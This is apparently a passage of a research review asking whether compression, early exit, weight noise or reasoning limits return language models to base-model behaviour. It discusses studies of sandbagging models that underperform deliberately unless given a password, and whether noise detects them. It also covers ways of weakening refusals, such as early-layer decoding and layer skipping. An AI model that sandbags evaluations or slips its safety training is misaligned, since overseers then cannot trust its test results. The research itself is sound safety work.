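A model's preference for stereotypes can weaken while its answers to ambiguous questions get worse. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) pruned the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and measured its preference for stereotypes, its answers to ambiguous questions, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

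| Version | "Not stated" on UnQover | "Unknown" on BBQ | Stereotyped sentence preferred | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.2% | 86.3% | 60.8% | 68.7% |
| SparseGPT, quarter removed | 72.4% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 68.5% |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 78.4% | 82.5% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| SparseGPT 2:4, half removed | 28.5% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.4% |

In the last row, the model chose the correct "not stated" answer on UnQover slightly less often than it would have by guessing among the three options. Its preference for stereotyped sentences had fallen a little, and its general knowledge had dropped sharply. The simplest explanation is that the model had lost the ability to recognise when a question has no answer. A reader who saw only the UnQover result would conclude that pruning had made the model far more biased.

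The choice of calibration text explains part of the collapse. Proskurina and colleagues used short sentences from StereoSet, which contain only about 4,000 different tokens. Adding 256 varied dialogues raised "not stated" answers under the 2:4 pattern from 28.5% to 42.5% and MMLU accuracy from 50.4% to 53.8%.

Even the direction of the change can depend on the test. When Proskurina and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove one in every four weights of Llama-3.1-8B, its share of correct answers rose from 30.1% to 35.6% on UnQover but fell from 76.4% to 67.1% on BBQ. For DeepSeek-8B, which the study classes as a base model, the share of correct answers on UnQover fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. If that label is right, a model can lose this kind of caution even if it has had no post-training. The study did not include both base and post-trained versions of any model.

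*Less Is More?*, a 2025 study of how models summarize opinions, found that pruning more of a model's weights could make its summaries less fair without making them worse overall. The pruning method affected fairness more than the calibration text did.

### Does rounding strengthen stereotypes?

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that quantization tended to increase bias in models' written answers but reduce it in sentence comparisons. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with AWQ lowered its preference for stereotyped sentences on one test from 73.4% to 66.7%, but raised its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions from 3.8 to 13.0. They attribute the lower preference to uncertainty, because the quantized models assigned lower probability to both the stereotyped sentences and the alternatives. They believe the written answers show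 quantization's real effect on bias.

That conclusion may be premature, because the same rounding also made Llama a much weaker model, cutting its MMLU accuracy from 63.1% to 42.6%. Random guessing alone can't explain the rise, since it would move a signed BBQ score towards zero. But the model may have chosen "can't be determined" less often while leaning towards stereotypes as much as before, like the damaged model in the invented example.

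The rise wasn't a general effect of damage either. Using another method to round Llama's weights to 4 bits and its activations to 8 cut the model's MMLU accuracy almost as much, to 47.5%, but its BBQ score fell to 2.3. Qwen2.5-14B kept an accuracy of 74.6% at 3 bits, and its BBQ score stayed at 2.2.

A test of pronouns gives somewhat stronger evidence that quantization makes models rely more on stereotypes. Models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, in sentences that either fitted or contradicted stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Quantization generally reduced accuracy, and reduced it more on the sentences that contradicted a stereotype. This resembles how the busy participants failed to draw conclusions that clashed with a stereotype. Quantization could still have left the models' association between gender and jobs unchanged and weakened only their control over it.

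Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that quantization made models less toxic. At 3 bits, Llama's toxicity on one set of prompts fell from 88.9% to 52.4%, and Qwen's from 56.5% to 19.4%. The prompts asked for toxic text, so some of the drop may come from the models following instructions less well. The study tested four post-trained models and none of their base models.

### Answers that change in both directions

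Hua, Lotfi and Chen tested 10 instruction-tuned models and 50 quantized versions of them on 13 sets of questions and prompts. On one set, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, even without a significant change in the overall score. Across all the tests, 11.4% of changes in overall scores were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and about half of these were improvements.

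This helps to explain why *Quantization Undoes Alignment* found that 3-bit rounding made some unbiased items biased. Items that start out unbiased can only change towards bias, so counting only those items leaves out any changes away from it. If rounding were undoing post-training that had reduced bias, changes towards bias should outnumber changes away from it, but Hua and colleagues found no such general pattern.

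The answers the model had been least sure of were the most likely to change. On most tests, 10–20% of highly uncertain answers changed, compared with less than 2% of confident ones. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before rounding it, more of its answers changed. On BBQ, the models gave almost no probability to "unknown" and split the rest nearly evenly between the two people. A small rounding error can switch such an answer from either person to the other without making the model favour stereotypes.

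Changes that cancel out overall can still harm particular groups. On BBQ, biased answers about men rose by 18.6 percentage points in one 4-bit version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, while biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in a version of the largest. Xu and colleagues saw similar differences in a base model, Llama-2-13B. Storing it at 8 bits raised its BBQ bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. Compression can therefore affect groups unevenly even when a model has had no post-training for it to undo.

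## Do a model's earlier layers still give base-model answers?

Unlike rounding and pruning, early exit leaves a model's stored weights unchanged and takes the answer before the last layers have run. That answer could resemble the base model's if post-training mainly changed those last layers and the earlier layers already contained something like a finished base-model answer. The second condition is doubtful, because a base model's own answers also come from its last layer.

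### How layers build an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, and every layer adds to that list twice. Attention adds information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward block then adds the result of a further calculation on that token alone:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

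Here $x_\ell$ is the state entering layer ℓ, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds, and $m_\ell$ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model rescales the state and multiplies it by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

The state has the same length at every layer, so researchers can feed an earlier layer's state into this final step and see which tokens score highest. This readout, called the logit lens, is unreliable for early layers, which may represent information differently from the last layer. The tuned lens therefore replaces each state $x_\ell$ with $A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell$ before the final step. Researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible.

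Reading out an intermediate layer for research doesn't affect the model's answer, so a token that a lens decodes at layer 10 may never appear in the output unless someone stops the computation there. Early exit stops at an intermediate layer and uses its readout as the answer, usually to save computation. When layers are skipped or permanently deleted, the later layers still run, but they receive a state unlike those they received in training.

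### Early layers favour common words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow four models as they predicted the next token in Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of these early guesses.

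According to Gupta and colleagues, the first layers predict very common words because they have gathered little of the context and can't yet draw on facts stored in the middle layers. Someone who had to guess the next word of a sentence without seeing the rest of it would also do best to pick a very common one. When the right word was one like "the", it first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20.

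The frequency tests used base models, and their later layers replaced most of the common words, so those words weren't base-model answers that post-training had hidden. Given the earlier request for a tiramisu recipe, a post-trained model starts on the recipe and a base model may write a second request, but the first layer of either would probably favour something like "the" or a comma. That is a return to word frequency, though someone who noticed only that the recipe had disappeared might call it reversion to the base model. Stopping a base model and its post-trained version at the same layer would help to separate the two explanations. If both produce the same common words, the loss of post-training can't be the reason.

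The frequency guesses may also come partly from the lens. With the plain logit lens, early layers mostly gave rare tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attributed to a faulty readout. They also retrained the tuned lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. But a tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output. If an early state contains almost no useful information, the closest match is the average of all final outputs, which is roughly word frequency, and the lens can produce that average without using the state. The result is therefore better evidence that early layers lack the information for a specific answer than that they contain a guess.

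A tuned lens trained on a post-trained model could also hide a base-like answer in the middle layers, because it learns to translate states into post-trained answers.

### Which layers post-training changes

Some comparisons suggest that post-training changes the later layers most. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. On web text, their internal states were similar at every depth, but on instructions they differed in the later layers.

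Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar pattern for refusals in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models. A simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the base models' early layers, and post-training did not systematically improve its accuracy. Post-training instead strengthened the step from recognising harm to refusing. The researchers measured how far each component moved the model's internal state towards words of refusal and away from words of compliance, and how much more it did so for harmful requests. The feed-forward blocks' net contribution grew in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of these blocks' push towards refusal in base models and 64% in post-trained ones.

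An early exit might then cut off most of the refusal but leave the recognition of harm intact. However, Weng and colleagues used a readout like the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers. If an early layer prepares a refusal in a form that only later layers turn into words, the refusal would seem to come from the later layers.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) avoided this problem by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In a pair of 32-layer Llama models, copying the first half of the layers restored refusals to 18, 2 and 10 out of 30 requests from three test sets. Copying the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. In a pair of 28-layer Qwen models, copying the second half worked as well as copying the first or slightly better on two test sets, and clearly better on the third. When Zong and colleagues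 copied only feed-forward blocks, four layers at a time, layers 8–11 gave the largest gain in all six searches.

The two studies can both be right if middle layers prepare the refusal and late layers put it into words. Copying only the late layers would then have little effect, because the signal they act on would be missing. The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen model had already learned to reason from another model's outputs before the safety training, so it was not a base model. The experiment therefore located the effects of only one later round of safety training.

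Other studies found changes in early layers or in internal states more generally. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten early attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that respond most to an opinion stated in the prompt, but left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the difference between a base model's internal states and a fine-tuned model's often reveals what the fine-tuning was about, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) reports that base and post-trained models represent truthfulness in much the same way but refusal differently. A post-trained model's early and middle layers therefore can't substitute for its base model's.

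*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far each layer's prediction was from the same model's final prediction. In six pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model settled on its output later. The gap remained when Zhou compared only tokens on which both models ended up about equally certain. In the later layers, the KL divergence from the final prediction was 0.43 higher in post-trained models with the plain readout and 0.76 higher with the tuned lens. Stopping at the same late layer should therefore change a post-trained model's output more than a base model's. But the measure compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the post-trained model's unfinished prediction looks like the base model's answer.

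An experiment in the same study comes closer to testing that. Zhou replaced the feed-forward blocks in the last 14 of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers with those of its base model, leaving the first 20 layers post-trained. The table compares the modified model with the intact one.

| Measure | Intact post-trained model | With late base-model blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Score for sounding like an assistant | 4.73 | 3.93 |
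| Format instructions followed | 57% | 41% |
| General knowledge questions correct | 52% | 48% |
| Reasoning problems correct | 85% | 93% |

Replacing early blocks instead left the assistant score at 4.75. When the late blocks were replaced, the trained manner faded while knowledge and reasoning mostly survived, as the reversion hypothesis would predict, although the last two rows rest on only 60 questions and 40 problems. Zhou chose Gemma because swaps affected its predictions most, and presents the result as a case study. The scores don't measure how close the altered model came to its base. The swap also put in base-model weights, so simply leaving out the late layers might not have the same effect.

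### Harmful replies from early layers

The best-known evidence that early layers are unaffected by safety training comes from Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*. They gave harmful requests to two chat models and kept the ones each model refused, 169 for Llama 2 13B and 157 for Vicuna 13B. They then made each reply start from one of the first five layers, and three people rated every reply as harmful, safe or not informative. Replies that started from early layers were more often harmful than normal replies, especially in Vicuna, but also more often uninformative. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that harmful information remains in the early layers and that safeguards act in later ones.

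The uninformative replies complicate this conclusion because they show that the method also damaged the models' writing. The models normally refused the selected requests, so nearly every reply was safe to begin with, and almost any disturbance would lower the share of safe replies. Ordinary damage could produce both results by turning some replies into nonsense and causing others to answer the request instead of refusing it.

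The design makes this explanation more likely. Only the first token of each reply came from an early layer, and the whole model wrote the rest. The early state also went to the end of the model without translation, which tends to produce rare tokens, as the logit lens results showed. A sample reply in the raters' instructions begins with the fragment "tery" and then gives a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the opening words, so a stray fragment in place of "I cannot" may be enough to prevent a refusal. In that case, the harmful content would have come from the full model, not its early layers. Starting replies with random tokens would be a good way to check this.

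The ratings were rough. Agreement between raters was 0.324, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they were instructed to count a reply as harmful if it seemed very likely to become harmful. The experiment also didn't include base models, and a base model wouldn't necessarily write a harmful reply. In *SafeEvo* (2026), base models refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests.

In another experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used later layers and 100 requests with disguised wording. An automated rater judged that Llama 2 answered 39% of the requests when run normally and 40% when replies started from layer 25 of 40, the most effective single layer. The figure reached 55% only when the researchers counted a request as answered if any layer after the thirteenth produced an answer. They infer that different layers block different requests. That may be so, but a model given many slightly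 disturbed attempts at each request would probably answer more of them anyway.

### Leaving an image encoder early

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder, which is also a stack of layers, turns the picture into numbers, and a language model processes those numbers along with the text. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the numbers come from a different encoder layer than the one used in training. They gave LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision harmful written requests paired with harmless pictures. They report that using output from earlier encoder layers made harmful answers more likely in all three models, though the effect varied irregularly from layer to layer.

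Bachu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train LLaVA-1.5's language model to answer safely when the picture came from a particular layer. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this training, averaged over groups of layers. The last column shows how well the model answered ordinary questions about pictures before the training.

| Encoder layers used | Harmful, automated rating: before / after | Harmful, human rating: before / after | Picture questions correct |
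|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75% / 45% | 30% / 18% | 25% |
| 9–16 | 70% / 48% | 55% / 20% | 47% |
| 17–24 | 49% / 21% | 66% / 13% | 74% |

The training reduced harmful answers in every group by both measures, and accuracy on picture questions hardly changed. The size of the original problem is less clear, because the last group includes the layer the model normally uses, so these averages don't directly compare early exits with normal use.

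The earliest layers also produced the most harm by the automated rating but the least by the human rating. Bachu and colleagues note that exits from early layers sometimes led to incomplete or incoherent replies. Their automated classifier could mark a reply as unsafe for merely agreeing to a dangerous request, and it once flagged a single Cyrillic letter. Human raters may have seen less harm in replies like these.

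Reversion to pretraining is a poor explanation for the extra harmful answers. The encoder processes only the picture. The language model handles refusals, and all of it ran in these tests with its post-training intact. Bachu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen during their safety training, so the improvement came only from changes to the language model. Even if a developer had previously tuned one of these encoders, skipping its later layers wouldn't remove any refusal training from the language model.

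Their own explanation is that the language model received input unlike anything in its training, and its safety training didn't carry over. The low accuracy on picture questions supports this, since the model evidently couldn't make much sense of the pictures from the first eight layers' output. The language model might still have answered as its base model would, as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude models did in settings their safety training hadn't covered. Comparing its answers with the base model's would test that, but even if they matched, the cause would be unfamiliar input and not a loss of layers.

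The same explanation could apply when a language model skips some of its layers. Bachu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which skipping a few layers made Vicuna and Llama-2 more vulnerable to attack. The layers after the skipped ones would have received states unlike those they received in training, so the models could have become less safe without returning to base-model behaviour.

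## Does random noise bring back suppressed behaviour?

Rounding, pruning and skipping layers each damage a model in a particular pattern, which may spare some behaviours more than others. Random noise has no such pattern, so it is a simpler test of whether damage brings back earlier behaviour. Some researchers also hope to use noise to expose a model's hidden abilities.

### What noise does to a weight update

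To put noise in a model's weights, researchers add a separate random number to each one:

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here θ is the list of weights, ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. With σ = 0.001, about two thirds of the weights move by less than 0.001. The noisy copy stays fixed, so it makes the same errors whenever it reads the same text. Activation noise is added while the model runs, usually with new random numbers for each token, so the errors vary within a single reply.

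Too little noise changes nothing and too much produces gibberish, so experimenters try a range of noise levels. They also test each level with many random draws, because one draw may help a model and another may harm it.

Weight noise doesn't push a model's weights back towards the base model. In the models that Yu, Yu and colleagues studied, post-training typically changed each weight by 0.002 or less, so noise with σ = 0.001 is of a similar size. But it is as likely to add to each of those changes as to cancel it, and over billions of weights the two effects almost exactly balance. The weight update keeps its full strength on average. If *u* is the update and *e* is noise of the same overall size, the noisy model's distance from its base is about

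$$\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\lVert u\rVert$$

which is 41% further away than before. Any reversion under noise would therefore have to come from trained behaviour being more sensitive to errors than pretrained behaviour is.

### Models that fail on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test. This worries developers because they decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous abilities. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found that adding noise to the weights of sandbagging models could considerably improve their scores, while ordinary models tended to get worse. The effect appeared both in models prompted to underperform and in models fine-tuned to do so.

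Only the fine-tuned models provide much evidence about losing post-training. A prompted model fails because its prompt tells it to, and noise can stop it from following that instruction without undoing anything it learned in training. In a fine-tuned model, noise has to disrupt a trained behaviour. Even then, as with unlearning, the model would return to its state before that fine-tuning, which is not necessarily a base model.

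The usual measure of success is the improvement ratio, a model's best accuracy at any noise level divided by its accuracy without noise. This ratio can mislead. For example, a model told to give wrong answers may score 10% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. If noise reduces the model to guessing, the ratio is 2.5, even though none of the hidden knowledge has come back.

The ratio is also higher for models that start with lower accuracy, given the same gain. A gain of 3 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.075 for a model that starts at 40%, but 1.038 for one that starts at 80%. And because the ratio uses the best of several scores, it will tend to exceed 1 even when noise has no effect. If a model's true accuracy is 50% and it answers 100 new questions at each of five noise levels, its best score will average about 56%, for a ratio of 1.12.

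### Noise as a sandbagging detector

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested noise on models trained to sandbag as part of a larger exercise. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of them were, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. One, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tests, and the other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The second team classified one of the five models correctly, and two once it was allowed to train them.

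Taylor and colleagues tested noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The password made a good control because the same weights perform normally when it is in the prompt. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. This was statistically significant (p = .018), but the ratios varied too much for the difference to be much use for detection. If the ratios followed bell curves, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a non-sandbagged one in only about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the difference may also arise because sandbagged tasks start from lower scores, so the same gain produces a larger ratio.

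Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two tests of reasoning and science, but noise often helped the unlocked version nearly as much. In models that had only been prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. Noise therefore seems to disrupt an instruction in the prompt much more easily than a behaviour learned in training, although scores below chance could account for some of the difference between these ratios.

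Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored performance on that task in both sandbagging models, so their abilities were still easy to reach. If any disturbance tended to bring back older behaviour, noise should have done much better than it did. The result may not hold for other models, because both sandbagging models were made from the same Llama model.

### Noise also improves ordinary models

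Gan and Isola (2026) showed in *Neural Thickets* that large models with no suppressed behaviour often improve when noise is added, so a gain under noise is not by itself good evidence of suppression. They added noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how many noisy copies beat the original. The share that did grew steadily with model size, which may be why noise helped even the unlocked 70-billion-parameter models in the auditing games.

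Across 500 noisy copies and seven tasks, copies that did better at one task tended to do worse at others. Gan and Isola's training method makes up to 5,000 noisy copies, keeps the best and chooses each answer by a vote among them. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation. Some of the gains came from writing answers in the format the grader expects rather than from better reasoning.

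Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested how many such gains were luck. They made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models, kept each model's 20 best copies on one set of school-level maths problems, and retested them on another set. For 12 of the models, at least one of these copies still beat the original. But on average only a fifth of them did, so most of the apparent improvements were due to chance.

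They also offer an explanation for the real ones. Instead of retraining a model's weights, they learned one fixed list of numbers for each layer and added it to the model's internal state whatever the input. This raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same as a standard fine-tuning method. They think the model already has the skill, that training only has to push the model into a state where it uses that skill, and that random noise sometimes gives a similar push.

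To test this, Gröger and colleagues took nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or returning only the last word of the input, and measured how far they could change a successful push before it stopped working. The random search produced a lasting improvement 17% of the time for the quarter of cases where the push could be changed most, and never for the quarter where it could be changed least.

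However, the measured angles don't quite fit this explanation. A push kept at least half its benefit when turned up to 50 degrees from its trained direction, but the push from an untrained random update was typically about 86 degrees away. Most noise should therefore fall well outside that 50-degree range, unless other directions work too. If the explanation is broadly right, noise is most likely to bring out behaviours that many different changes to the model would produce, and these needn't be the behaviours it learned first.

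In one of Gan and Isola's experiments, noise did draw out patterns from pretraining. They trained a small network to continue curves, then gave it the start of a straight line. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, copies of the network with added noise continued the line in many different ways, following the kinds of curve it had seen. After training on lines alone, the noisy copies varied very little, and without any training the noise had almost no effect. Noise can evidently move a network between patterns it has learned instead of just breaking it. But this network had no post-training, so none of those patterns had been suppressed.

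### How much noise refusals can withstand

If noise returned a chat model to its base, some amount of noise should remove its refusals without removing its general ability. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested chat models on general knowledge, maths, coding and harmful requests while moving their weights further and further in a random direction. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The researchers call the stable region a basin.

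Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score with noise of up to 0.001, while its maths and general knowledge scores held steady up to 0.0015. Its coding score began to slip at about the same point, falling from 88% to 54% at 0.0045 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen and Llama, the safety basin was as wide as the general knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. Mistral was the only model whose safety basin was much narrower than its general knowledge basin. Refusals disappeared early in one of the three models, which suggests that their fragility depends on how a developer trained the model and isn't a general property of post-training.

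The basins were also wider in larger models. Qwen2.5-32B's basin was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter version, and the smallest Qwen model hardly had one. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more improved copies nearby. Chen and colleagues plotted a single random direction for each model, which shows what noise typically does, while Gan and Isola searched hundreds of directions for exceptions.

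An earlier study, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), had concluded that only safety has a basin and that abilities such as maths and history change quite differently under noise. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to measurement. A score based on the probabilities a model gives to answers changes smoothly as noise increases, whereas a count of right and wrong answers stays flat until the model's choices start to change. If they are right, refusals and knowledge can only be compared fairly when both are scored the same way. Chen and colleagues left out base models, saying these can't hold a conversation, so their results can't show whether a model past the edge of its safety basin answers like its base model.

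Shahani, Scheutz and colleagues (2025) report in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* that adding noise to the activations of several open models raised the rate of harmful output, by 27% at most, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. Deeper safety training gave no extra protection. This is some evidence against the idea that refusals are fragile because safety training mostly changes the opening words of a reply, since training that reaches further into the reply should then have helped.

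Harmful output could increase while reasoning remains intact either because the model reverts to its pretrained behaviour or because noise selectively damages its refusals. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of how robust refusals are.

Noise can also improve safety. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence against jailbreak prompts. The defence adds random noise to the numbers representing the input text and combines the results as the model writes each token. A jailbreak that depends on exact wording may fail when the model receives many slightly different versions of it. Combining the results averages out the random errors that a single noisy run would contain.

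### Refusals that change without any damage

Even an undamaged model doesn't always make the same decision about the same request. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token *i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

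A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the model always picks the top one. The random seed is the number that determines the computer's random choices.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four chat models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

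| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The changes at temperature 0 are surprising because the seed should make no difference there. Larsen attributes them to tiny differences in how graphics processors round their calculations and to inconsistent labelling. At least 9 of the 81 changes in Qwen 2.5 came from the labelling alone. The choice of judge also affects the results. With a different judge, Llama's overall figure was 32%.

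Most of the instability was in requests where it is unclear what the model should do. In Llama, 89% of the requests that seemed to involve copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. More randomness didn't make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the replies were less coherent.

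Larsen found that one reply from Llama matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. None of these differences involved any loss of post-training, so a study of noise has to show that adding noise changes more decisions than running the intact model again. Comparing a single run before adding noise with a single run after would not separate the effect of the noise from the ordinary variation between runs.

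### Why noise can lower a refusal rate without reversion

Suppose a model refuses when its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying, and call the gap between the two *m*. If noise shifts that gap by a random amount with standard deviation *s*, the chance that the decision flips is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. A decision with a gap equal to *s* flips 16% of the time, and one with a gap three times as large flips about 0.1% of the time. The noise has no preferred direction, so a narrow refusal can become an answer and a narrow answer can become a refusal.

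The overall refusal rate can still fall a lot, because a chat model refuses most harmful requests, so it can lose many more refusals than it can gain. In this invented example, noise flips one in ten decisions, whether the model originally refused or complied.

| Invented case (100 requests each) | Refused before noise | Refused after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model, harmful requests | 90 | 82 |
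| Post-trained model, harmless requests | 5 | 14 |
| Base model, harmful requests | 20 | 26 |

Noise moves every rate in the table towards 50%. The first row alone would also fit reversion, since the post-trained model moves towards the base model's rate of 20%, but the other rows do not. Base models seldom refuse harmless requests, so a model returning to its base should refuse fewer of them, and here the post-trained model refuses more. The base model also becomes more likely to refuse, although it has no safety training to lose.

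Testing harmless requests is therefore an easy way to tell the two explanations apart, and it doesn't require a base model. Real models won't follow the example exactly, because noise rarely flips their confident decisions and can favour one kind of answer. The drift may also be small until the noise is much larger than that from ordinary compression, since the random errors in Kaya's tests barely changed the averages.

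## Does less reasoning time bring back base-model tendencies?

Limiting a model's reasoning reduces the number of steps in its computation but leaves each step intact, whereas noise makes each step less accurate. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers, and each token takes another pass through all the model's layers. Early exit also saves computation, but by running fewer layers per token. A model that has to stop reasoning early does less computation before it answers, but its weights are intact, which makes a reasoning limit the closest machine counterpart to mental load in people.

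Researchers often set the limit on reasoning by budget forcing, which Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When the model reaches the limit, a program inserts an end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer at once. If the model tries to stop too early, the program inserts "Wait," and the model keeps reasoning.

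Models can learn to work within a short reasoning limit, so imposing one doesn't always reduce their capacity. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training under a fixed limit improved accuracy within that limit but reduced the benefit of longer reasoning. When allowed 64,000 tokens, a Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token limit scored 9.1 points lower on a science test than it had before that training. A test of reversion therefore needs a model that normally reasons for longer than the limit allows.

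### Training models to reason about rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to consult safety rules as part of their reasoning. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in the prompt, had the model reason about them and answer, and filtered the results. It trained the model on the filtered results with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model learned to recall the rules by itself. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with scores from a second model that was given the rules.

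Cutting this reasoning short removes part of a procedure that post-training taught, so some loss of safety would be unsurprising even if nothing pulled the model back towards its base. How the model answers instead is more informative. It might help with a harmful request, as a base model often would, or use a quicker habit that post-training also taught, such as automatic refusal.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) gives an extreme example of such a habit. It tested a method that trains a model to refuse harmful requests immediately, with a fixed piece of text in place of real reasoning. A small Qwen3 model trained this way refused 83.6% of a set of harmless prompts. Base models rarely refuse harmless requests, so a model can respond quickly and crudely without behaving like its base model.

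### Tracing unsafe answers to an earlier model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, argue that models trained to reason about rules keep unsafe behaviour from an earlier stage of training. They paired seven reasoning models as teachers with six non-reasoning models as students, in all 42 combinations. The teachers saw the rules while writing their reasoning and answers, and the students then trained on these examples without seeing the rules. The students were inconsistent, giving safe answers in more than half of eight attempts for many requests that they had answered unsafely.

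Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its earlier version to trace the unsafe answers. The KL divergence between the two versions' predictions, averaged over all tokens of the request and answer, was lower for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The versions' internal states at the last token were also more alike when the answer was unsafe.

They turned this finding into a safety method. The student writes eight answers, and a program keeps the one for which the student's internal state is least like the earlier version's. The table shows the average change compared with taking a single answer. The safety columns give the reduction in successful harmful requests on three tests, so a negative number means more succeeded.

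| How the program chose an answer | Safety: DAN | Safety: WildJailbreak | Safety: StrongREJECT | Loss in maths | Loss in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Highest KL divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Least similar internal state | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Least similar internal state, after reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% |

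Pathmanathan and Huang call the earlier version the "base model", but every student had already been through instruction tuning. Their results therefore link unsafe answers to an earlier post-trained model, not to pretraining. They also applied the method to ordinary instruction tuning, where the earlier versions were pretrained models. In that case, choosing the least similar internal state changed the three safety results by only 0.8%, −0.5% and 2.3%. This comparison comes closest to testing the reversion hypothesis, and it provides little support for it.

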